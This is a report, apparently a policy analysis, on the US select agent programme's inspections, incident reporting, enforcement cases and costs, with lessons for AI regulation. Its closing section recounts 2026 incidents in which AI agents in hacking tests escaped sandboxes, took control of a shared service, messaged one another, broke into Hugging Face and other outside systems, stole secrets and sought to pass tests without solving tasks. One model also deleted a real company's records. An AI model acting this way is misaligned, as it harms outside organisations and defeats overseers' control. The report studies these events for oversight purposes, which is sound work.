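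GAO also found that the programme had too few inspectors. In August 2017, CDC had 7 vacancies among its 51 inspector posts, while APHIS had 11 posts, up from 7 in 2015. APHIS inspectors generally spent between half and three-quarters of their time travelling. One APHIS security specialist also had to inspect ventilation systems, which was outside his expertise. Most laboratory representatives nonetheless thought that inspectors were generally competent and that their reports were fair and accurate.

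The shortage delayed inspection reports. In 2016, CDC took from 4 to 224 working days to issue its reports and missed its 30-day target for 27 per cent of them. But the Federal Select Agent Program later issued every report on time from 2022 to 2024, and took 19 working days on average in 2025. Almost all of that year's late reports resulted from a lapse in government funding, which limited the programme's work for 43 days.

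Both departments agreed with all 11 recommendations that GAO made in 2017, and GAO now lists every one as implemented. Most were addressed separately to CDC and APHIS, so they amount to six changes:

- **Reporting lines.** APHIS put in writing that the head of its half of the programme reports directly to the agency's top office.
- **Who inspects whom.** A joint procedure from December 2017 has each agency lead the inspections of the other's laboratories.
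- **Outside review.** An external review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence, and the programme planned regular assessments by an independent board.
- **Sharing lessons.** The programme agreed to tell laboratories about common violations, equipment failures and good practices. It had previously shared little, mainly for security reasons.
- **Staff and training.** The two agencies assessed their needs together and created joint courses for inspectors.
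- **Matching effort to risk.** The programme now uses scores to decide which laboratories to inspect and when.

"Implemented" means that GAO was satisfied with what the agencies did, which in two cases was less than it might seem. The programme resolved part of the problem by narrowing the rule. The 2015 agreement covered the whole agriculture department, but the 2017 procedure covers only laboratories that APHIS itself owns. One of the three inspections that GAO had criticised was at a laboratory owned by another of the department's agencies, so the same visit might comply with the new procedure.

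The scoring system also departs from GAO's request for a plan to find the riskiest laboratory activities, because it scores whole entities. One score reflects an entity's size, registered agents and other factors, and the other reflects past problems such as suspensions and severe inspection findings. This should send inspectors back to laboratories with a bad record. It is much less likely to send them to a laboratory like Dugway, where a dangerous practice could continue for years without producing a bad score because nobody had noticed it.

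## What do reports of theft, loss and release reveal?

Between inspections, the programme relies on laboratories to report problems. Anyone who discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent must notify CDC or APHIS, even if they are not registered, so the duty extends to hospital laboratories that the programme's inspectors never visit.

A theft is the unlawful taking of an agent, and a loss is a failure to account for it. A release is any event that exposes a worker or lets the agent past the primary containment barrier, such as the ventilated safety cabinet where people handle live cultures. A scratch from an infected animal or a jab from a contaminated needle counts as a release even if nobody falls ill.

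HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) sets out what a registered laboratory must do:

- Within 24 hours, it tells the programme by telephone, fax or email what happened, when and where, and how much of which agent was involved. For a release, it also estimates how many people were exposed and describes its response.
- It immediately reports a possible theft or loss to the police or another law enforcement agency.
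- It follows its own incident response plan, which may require it to tell a public health agency.
- Within seven days, it submits APHIS/CDC Form 3, a fuller account with supporting documents such as access logs.

A laboratory must report even if it is unsure whether the event counts. Officials then decide what happened and how dangerous it was, and sometimes visit the laboratory. If they confirm the event, they write to the laboratory about the causes and keep the case open until the laboratory has dealt with them.

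### Few losses and many exposures

The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft in 2024 and nine reports of losses. One laboratory recovered its missing material after reporting it. The other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) describes a similar pattern in 2020. Laboratories had destroyed samples by mistake in nine of that year's 13 losses and made accounting errors in the other four, and the FBI found no sign of a crime in any of them. These reports mostly show how well laboratories keep records. The absence of reported thefts is reassuring but not conclusive, because counting vials is a limited way to detect theft.

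Releases were far more common, with 273 reports in 2024. The programme agreed that 42 carried little or no risk of exposure, and the other 231 releases exposed workers to an agent. Laboratories gave 945 people medical follow-up, which ranged from symptom monitoring to antibiotics, and none of them fell ill.

| 2024 | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 |
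| People given medical follow-up | 69 | 876 |

Unregistered laboratories thus accounted for 70 per cent of the releases and 93 per cent of the people who needed follow-up. (The annual report is inconsistent about how many releases led to follow-up, giving 224 in one place and a breakdown that adds up to 231 in another, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

The causes reported in 2020 help to explain the difference:

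| Cause of release, 2020 | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 8 | 84 |
| Equipment failure | 19 | 0 |
| Spill | 16 | 1 |
| Failure of protective clothing or equipment | 13 | 0 |
| Needle or other sharp object | 12 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

(Registered laboratories gave two causes for six of their 69 releases.)

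Unregistered laboratories had between four and five people in follow-up for each release, while registered laboratories had fewer than one, probably because people in registered laboratories know they are handling something dangerous. A release there usually means a precaution has failed. In a hospital laboratory, a technician may grow a patient's sample on an open bench because nothing suggests it is unusual. When tests identify *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness and infects people easily through the air, everyone working nearby may need follow-up.

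These figures show that most known exposures happen outside the facilities that the programme licenses and inspects. An AI incident-reporting law that covered only registered test sites could likewise miss break-ins during routine tests elsewhere. The exposure figures do not prove that registration makes a laboratory safer, because the two groups of laboratories do different work and nobody reports how many samples each handles.

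### Why more reports may not mean more accidents

In 2012, CDC officials Henkel, Miller and Weyant published the first full analysis of these reports, covering 2004 to 2010. They found no thefts. Cossins writes in *Dude, Where's My SARS?* that laboratories reported 639 releases over the period. Of 3,412 transfers between laboratories, only one ended in a confirmed loss, a sample of the fungus that causes valley fever. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had apparently destroyed it.

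The releases led to 11 known infections, according to *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) from CIDRAP News, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease. Six people caught brucellosis and four caught tularaemia, both bacterial diseases, and one caught valley fever. None of them died or infected anyone else.

The number of reports rose about 17-fold, from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. Henkel and colleagues thought it more likely that laboratories had learned what they were supposed to report, partly from guidance that the programme issued in early 2008, than that they had become more dangerous. Unregistered laboratories came to submit slightly more than half of the reports in 2009 and 2010, which fits this explanation because they had less reason to know the rules. In October 2007, Claims Journal had presented a rise in reports as a rise in accidents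 under the headline *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*.

The Army laboratory at Fort Detrick is a clearer example because it published its incidents alongside the number of times people entered its laboratories. In 2010, staff entered its BSL-4 rooms 11,011 times and had six incidents, a rate of 0.054 per cent. The next year the rate was almost five times as high, at 0.261 per cent, but the laboratory had begun to record pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves to find out which gloves performed badly. Possible exposures in those rooms fell from three to one.

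A count of incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work people did and what they had to report. The national figures offer only rough denominators. About 10,000 people had approved access to select agents in each year of the CDC study, so 11 infections in seven years is about 1.6 per 10,000 people a year. Henkel and colleagues compared this favourably with scientific research and development generally, where the rate of work-related illness was 15.9 per 10,000 in 2009. But that rate covers illnesses of every kind, while the CDC study's covers only infections with listed agents. Many people with approval may also rarely handle an agent. With so few known infections, four unreported ones would raise the rate by over a third.

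### The infections that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber that researchers used to infect animals with airborne bacteria. Two months later, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent. The university reported neither incident at the time, according to the Dallas Morning News (2007).

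The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit in Austin that monitored biodefence research, brought the infections to light. It had been asking the university for records since October 2006, according to its press release *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, carried by Fierce Biotech. The university handed over emails about the *Brucella* case on 10 April 2007, the group said in a statement carried by Scoop. The university notified CDC that month, a year after doctors had confirmed the illness. The group then obtained documents about the Q fever cases and published them in June.

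CDC inspected the laboratory soon after the university's report, and on 30 June it ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. CDC sent 18 investigators in late July, and CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarises their findings. The university had done experiments that the programme had not approved, including some with *Brucella*. People without approval had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and three vials were missing. The university said that the infected worker had not been authorised to work with *Brucella*.

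University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That misunderstanding is plausible, and it might explain why they did not report the Q fever exposures, if they believed those researchers were not ill. It cannot explain the delay in reporting a confirmed case of brucellosis, which the university admitted it should have reported sooner.

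In February 2008, Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty for breaking the select agent rules. Its research had been suspended for almost eight months, and CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the university's new president had proposed the sum so that research could resume sooner. A spokesman for the health department's inspector general said there had been more than a dozen violations, each with a maximum penalty of $500,000, so the university could have been fined more than $6 million. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that the fine would deter others much and thought the publicity had hurt the university more.

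This was the programme's toughest enforcement, but it began with an outsider's persistence. Inspectors had visited the laboratory before and had not uncovered these infections. The Sunshine Project could obtain the emails because Texas A&M, as a public university, has to answer requests for its records. A private AI company generally does not, so a regulator would need another way to learn of a test that the company did not want to disclose, such as protected reports from employees.

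### Punishment and candour

Texas A&M's experience could teach other laboratories that hiding an accident makes the consequences much worse, but also that reporting one brings inspectors, who may then find a dozen other violations. If the university had reported the brucellosis case promptly, it would have had to explain why an unauthorised worker was cleaning up after an unapproved experiment. The laboratories with the most to hide have the strongest reasons not to report, even if the programme never punishes anyone for the accident itself.

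Of 275 registered entities, 201 reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015, and CDC suspected that some of them might be riskier than those that reported regularly. At CDC's request, HHS OIG surveyed 21 entities. Seven had never reported anything and said they had had nothing to report. They tended to be smaller, with an average of three laboratories compared with nine at the others, which makes their answer more believable. HHS OIG found no evidence of under-reporting, but it did not verify the answers. It relied partly on CDC's inspectors not having cited these entities for failing to report.

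The entities said more about why someone might not report. Ten described obstacles to reporting, and eight of those mentioned fear of the consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation. Eleven of the 21 wanted clearer assurance that they could report without being punished. One suggested a separate form for releases, because a form that also covers theft makes a needle accident look like a crime. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety official at the University of Chicago, similarly told CIDRAP News in 2013 that he thought treating laboratory exposures as an occupational health matter would encourage people to report them.

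CDC says that a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, and that it first tries to help the laboratory comply. It can still take action against a laboratory that fails to report. Punishing concealment while treating prompt reports leniently seems right, and it would suit AI testing too. But promising complete immunity would also excuse the violations that caused the accident. The regulator would also need a realistic chance of discovering concealed incidents, because otherwise staying silent would still be safer than reporting.

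### Canada's broader reporting system

Canada requires laboratories to report a much wider range of accidents. Its rules cover all licensed work with pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, which includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus* as well as the most dangerous microbes. Since December 2015, licensed laboratories have had to report to a national system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada. They must then explain what caused each exposure and how they have addressed those causes.

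*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones. There were 67.5 exposures per 1,000 active licences, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, though the difference was not statistically significant. The increase may partly reflect better reporting after the government held webinars and courses on the rules. The median delay between an incident and the report was five days, the shortest since 2020. Some of that delay may be time before anyone realised an exposure had occurred.

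By the same measure, American registered laboratories had a higher rate, about 178 exposures per 1,000 entities in 2024, but they work with more dangerous agents, and one registration may cover many rooms. Canadian licences are also a crude denominator, because the system does not record how many people work under each one.

The design of the reporting form also affects what people report. In March 2018, Canada added questions with specific examples of human factors, such as cutting corners or managers allowing too little time. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found that the share of causes attributed to human factors rose from around 10 per cent in the system's early days to around 25 per cent later, with the biggest increase in the year the form changed. They suggest that the examples helped people recognise their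 own part in an accident. An AI regulator that asked only about technical failures might likewise hear little about deadlines or unchecked settings.

As in the United States, many of the people affected were doing diagnostic work. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied all 1,058 people affected from 2016 to 2024 and found that 56 per cent worked in hospitals. Only 36 people had a confirmed or suspected infection. The route of exposure was unknown for 11 of them, compared with about one in ten of the others. Those with infections were also about half as likely to have had an occupational health consultation within a week of exposure. One likely reason is that some did not know they had been exposed until they fell ill, and so had no accident to report.

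## What has the programme cost, and has it made people safer?

In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Casman and colleagues tried to measure how the select agent rules had affected research by comparing published work on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the 2001 and 2002 Acts. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They then divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two databases of federal grants. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

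| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became less efficient but did not shrink. Funding grew after 2001, the number of papers a year rose markedly, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left.

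The cost of a paper on *Klebsiella*, the control, rose by half even though the select agent rules did not apply to it. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen at the same rate without the rules, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The study's headline estimate, a two- to fivefold increase, is closer to the unadjusted figures.

Even the smaller figures may not be due to the rules. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that Dias and colleagues acknowledged they could not match funding to specific papers. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and universities had begun to expect researchers to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse is not a neutral critic, because he helped design the original transfer rules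 as co-chair of a government committee, but these are reasonable objections.

The sudden increase in funding is another possible cause, because money for a new vaccine or building may produce no papers for years, if ever. It might also explain why anthrax research fared so much worse than Ebola research under the same laws, since anthrax was used in the 2001 letter attacks and was an obvious target for new spending. The difference might also arise because Ebola researchers already worked at BSL-4 behind tight access controls, so the rules may have affected them less.

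The effects on collaboration were mixed. Dias and colleagues had expected research to become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions, but more organisations took part after 2002 and they worked together more. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola and fewer on anthrax. The decline in anthrax papers was in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which the rules should have affected least. Something other than the rules may have caused the decline, or the rules may have discouraged people well beyond the work they covered.

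Researchers mostly complained about delay and paperwork. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Casman's interviewees said money went to guards, cameras and walls, and that some thought their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had waited nine months for a German institute to send a virus sample from an American soldier who had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. She blamed both American laws and similar ones abroad.

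### What laboratories and inspectors spend

Before the 2003 regulations took effect, The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents* gave estimated compliance costs of $23,400 to $730,400 per institution. The range is wide because some institutions had much more to change than others. A laboratory with a lockable freezer in a shared corridor might need new walls, while one that already handled dangerous viruses might need little more than new paperwork.

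Some of this money came out of research budgets. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research funding for required security upgrades. More than 20 per cent said the rules were affecting their collaborations.

The cost of inspections is better documented. GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) calculated that five federal departments and agencies spent about $2.1 million inspecting select agent laboratories from the start of fiscal year 2010 to August 2011. CDC and APHIS accounted for about $1.2 million of this. The total covers direct costs such as inspectors' time and travel, so it is much less than the cost of running the whole programme.

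Inspections also cost the laboratories money. An average inspection took 380 hours of staff time, worth nearly $15,000, and involved 48 people. At that rate, the programme's 196 inspections in 2024 would have cost laboratories about $2.9 million, before adjusting for inflation. This is probably too high, because GAO surveyed only entities that had overlapping inspections, and these tended to be large. Even so, the inspections themselves seem cheap compared with the buildings, guards and extra staff that laboratories need to pass them.

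Preparing for inspections can also interrupt research, a burden that staff time doesn't fully measure. Army laboratory staff described three to four months of intense preparation for inspections by the Army's own inspector general, and some laboratory workers told GAO that research stopped for weeks beforehand. They updated records and checked equipment, but also cleaned and painted floors, which probably did little for safety. But entities said inspections helped them correct deficiencies and make the case for better resources.

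### Several inspectors for the same laboratory

GAO's main concern was duplicate inspections. About 15 per cent of registered entities had separate inspections by more than one federal agency within two years. One Army laboratory had eight inspections or reviews between March 2009 and May 2011, several of them by an Army command to check that the laboratory was ready for other inspectors.

Overlap was not always wasteful. GAO listed nine things that a laboratory might have to do while inspectors were on site, and asked entities how many they had repeated for a second agency:

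| Agency whose inspection overlapped with one by CDC or APHIS | Overlapping inspections, fiscal years 2009 to 2011 | On-site activities repeated (median, out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | 34 | 3 |
| Army inspector general | 13 | 8 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 8 | 6 |

The transport inspectors mainly checked packaging and shipping, which CDC and APHIS did not examine as closely. The Army and Homeland Security inspectors checked much of what the programme's inspectors did, and sometimes arrived before a laboratory had time to fix the problems found in the previous inspection.

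Duplicate inspections proved fairly easy to reduce. The programme signed agreements to share information with other departments, trained their inspectors and took part in 47 joint inspections between autumn 2010 and March 2015. GAO then closed its recommendations as implemented. The Air Force had used an even simpler approach, accepting CDC's results and adding only its own review of staff reliability. AI companies could face similar duplication if state regulators, federal agencies and government customers all inspected the same test environment. Joint inspections would be easier to arrange at the start.

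### Delays and departures

A laboratory that wants to start work may wait much longer than one that only has to prepare for an inspection. The Federal Select Agent Program began 2024 with 12 applications still open from earlier years, including two from 2019. During the year it approved six, including one from 2019, and applicants withdrew two, including the other from 2019. The remaining four were still open at the end of the year.

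The government may not have caused all of the delay when an applicant waits five years for permission. An applicant can file before its laboratory is finished, or take years to fix problems found at the first inspection. The figures do not separate delays caused by applicants from delays caused by officials.

Individuals also have to wait for clearance. Each person who needs access must complete an FBI form and provide two fingerprint cards, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023). Hensley told Grant that clearance to enter the BSL-4 laboratory at Fort Detrick took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months to get into even a BSL-3 laboratory there. The Army adds its own requirements, including psychological and medical tests, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter waits.

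The burden of the 960 amendments approved in 2024 is harder to estimate. Some will have been a few lines of text, while others required a new risk assessment or a visit. The loss would be considerable if each one delayed an experiment by a month, but small if scientists could do other work in the meantime.

The programme has also shrunk. According to Morse, it had over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 people with approved access at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024 it had 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with approved access. The 105 withdrawals between 2015 and 2024 explain much of the fall.

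The burden did not necessarily drive out all 105 laboratories. A laboratory also withdraws when a grant ends, a scientist retires or it no longer needs the agent. All three entities that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agent. That may be true, but the burden could still have contributed, because a laboratory is more likely to decide that it can do without anthrax if keeping anthrax is expensive. The government has also shortened the list, which had grown to 79 agents by 2008 and later fell to 66, according to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper that argues for further reductions. A laboratory whose only listed agent was removed would have had no reason to stay registered.

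A smaller programme is not necessarily worse for safety. If laboratories gave up samples they were keeping only out of habit, fewer places now hold dangerous material and science has lost little. The loss is greater if they gave up useful research.

### Destroyed samples and prosecuted scientists

The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that many laboratories had destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them. The loss would be permanent, and old samples can show how a pathogen has changed over time. Morse replies that the programme worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money. Casadevall and Relman's claim is plausible, but no one has counted the losses.

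The select-agent rules hindered research on valley fever, for example, a lung disease that strikes about 50,000 people a year. John Galgiani at the University of Arizona wanted to know why it had become so common in the south of the state, but the fungus that causes it was then a select agent. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes laboratories destroying their samples instead of sending them to him. The rules offered little security, because anyone with some training could look for the fungus in Arizona's soil. The fungus is no longer on the list.

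Criminal cases frightened scientists more directly. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who was told to "clear out" old specimens. He took this to mean that he should keep anything useful, and he kept some tissue infected with anthrax. Prosecutors charged him under the USA PATRIOT Act with unjustified possession of a select agent, which carries up to ten years in prison. His supervisors protested that keeping specimens was normal in this kind of research.

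The best-known defendant was Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, and Butler signed a statement, which he later withdrew, saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts, and he received a two-year prison sentence. Forty-four of the convictions concerned money from research contracts, and the other three concerned a package of plague bacteria he had sent to Tanzania without the required permit.

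Many scientists believed Butler had gone to prison for reporting a problem. That is a damaging lesson for a programme that depends on laboratories to report their own losses. Morse reports that in a later survey, many select agent researchers said they worried that an accidental violation would harm their careers.

There is still a good case for strictness. Butler reported 30 vials of plague missing just over a year after the anthrax letters, when investigators could not assume a clerical error. The shipping rules protected couriers and airport staff who did not know what was in the package. In Foral's case, someone could have grown anthrax from the tissue. If the authorities excused respected scientists who broke the rules with good intentions, they would be trusting the kind of person the FBI came to suspect of sending the letters.

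The government's response in these cases was probably disproportionate. It could have investigated both men thoroughly and still dealt with an honest misunderstanding outside the criminal courts. Scientists do not seem to object to regulation as such. In the same survey, 93 per cent of the investigators who responded agreed that select agents should be regulated, though those who had left the field because of the rules were presumably less likely to respond.

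### Would more people have died without the programme?

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents. It also knows of no illness among the public and no outbreak among animals or plants caused by this work. This is a good record, especially as the laboratories have had many accidents.

The claim of no deaths covers only listed agents in regulated laboratories. In September 2009, Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium. The regulations exclude that strain because it is normally harmless. This is sensible, but it means that the claim does not count his death.

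It is harder to say how many deaths there would have been without the programme. Fatal laboratory infections were already rare in 2003. The Army had three at Fort Detrick in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was developing biological weapons there. Laboratories have since gained better safety cabinets, vaccines and drugs. National reporting of accidents began with the programme, so there is no earlier national count for comparison.

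When fatal accidents are rare, a period without one is only weak evidence that the programme works. Suppose that without the programme there would be one fatal accident every 20 years on average, and that accidents are independent. If the programme had no effect, the chance of no fatal accidents in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would be e<sup>−22/20</sup>, or about 33 per cent. If it halved the risk, the chance would be e<sup>−11/20</sup>, or about 58 per cent.

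Deliberate attacks are even rarer and pose the same problem. No thefts have been reported, which may be because locks and background checks deterred thieves or because hardly anyone tried to steal anything. The two events that prompted the American laws, Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria and the anthrax letters, are too few to establish a trend.

A determined attacker might also avoid laboratories by isolating an agent from nature. Casadevall and Relman accept that the rules make an important contribution for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and for agents that are hard to find there, such as Ebola virus. But many listed agents live in American soil, animals or insects, and people with some microbiological training could isolate them. In 2024 alone, CDC received 214 notifications of the tularaemia bacterium from diagnostic laboratories and others. For agents like this,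 the programme blocks the easiest route, which is to get them from a laboratory, but doesn't stop people from isolating them. Blocking that route still has some value, because Harris ordered plague bacteria by post even though he had microbiological training.

### Would the checks have stopped the anthrax letters?

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at Fort Detrick, sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies committee later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack that led Congress to tighten the rules came from someone authorised to work in the laboratory.

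Registration would not have stopped Ivins, because his laboratory would have qualified easily. An inventory would probably not have helped, since he could have grown more bacteria from a small sample. The security risk assessment is the clearest test, because he kept working with anthrax for years after it became compulsory in 2003. He must have passed it, so nothing on his record disqualified him.

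The stricter rules for Tier 1 agents, which the government added in 2012, fit Ivins's case much better. Morse says that the anthrax letters' apparent link to a federal laboratory played an important part in how the rules were designed. Besides continuing suitability assessments, the rules require yearly briefings on recognising suspicious behaviour and specific approval for access outside working hours. Investigators had pointed to Ivins's unusually long nights in the laboratory shortly before the letters were sent. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts also concluded in 2011 that anyone who checked his medical records would have found enough to disqualify him.

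These measures might have stopped him, but only if a colleague had been willing to act. A responsible official could easily have approved late hours for a respected senior scientist working on an urgent vaccine. Continuing assessment is also far more intrusive than a records check, and it can discourage people from seeking treatment for mental illness if they think they will lose their jobs as a result.

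### Benefits that do not depend on counting disasters

Some of the programme's benefits are easier to establish. In 2001, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain of anthrax, the strain used in the letters. CDC could name only those that had sent or received anthrax since April 1997, so its list was probably incomplete. In a similar case, investigators could now start from the programme's national database.

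The law also lets the police act earlier. At the time, prosecutors could convict Harris only of wire fraud, but today they could charge him with possessing the bacteria. Neither improvement is certain to prevent an attack, but both fill gaps that real cases exposed.

The programme has probably prevented some accidents too. Its inspectors have found broken equipment and unsafe practices, and laboratories have had to fix them. Nobody can say how many infections this avoided, or whether the number justifies the loss of research. A better answer would have required a count of accidents from before the rules took effect, or from similar laboratories that did not have to follow them. An AI regulator could still get a count from before its rules take effect by making developers report escapes from test environments for a year or two before it starts to license or inspect anyone. This would delay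 protection, which would be hard to defend if a serious escape happened in the meantime.

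## What went wrong in AI testing before release in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, three AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models taking hacking tests had acted without permission against outside people or organisations. The worst known damage was at Hugging Face, and it followed six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents running on several models. Two of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, were later involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service that was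 connected to the internet.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
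| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the shared service. Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
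| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, although one team had seen this in May and on-call staff had traced it in June. The leaders blocked the flaw they had found and let testing resume. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and then exploited a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

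The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. They were looking for ways to pass the test without solving its tasks. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests.

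Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose models were responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a model it could run on its own machines.

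OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from activity inside its own network that was separate from the attack. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack. Staff then took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read 956 stored secrets in that time, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

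### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI's first public account said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings from May to early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later acknowledged that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and that some of those warnings should have prompted an earlier response.

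OpenAI also blamed the way it had trained and tested the models. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems they had no reason to access. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules.

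OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Critics first complained about how little OpenAI had disclosed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner calling for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. A few days later, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI's full report in August met much of this demand but also gave critics more to object to. Axios concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

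OpenAI allowed an outside review. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 joined the attack. The reviewers took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier training incidents. The review therefore helps to establish what the agents did, but cannot confirm OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop them sooner. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

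### The contractor's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified its contractor, Irregular, and tried to contact the three organisations affected. The two it reached first had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

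That first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, the earliest in April. In August, while gathering records for a review by METR, Anthropic found runs that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records from tests, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) therefore gives a total of seven runs in four incidents:

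| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
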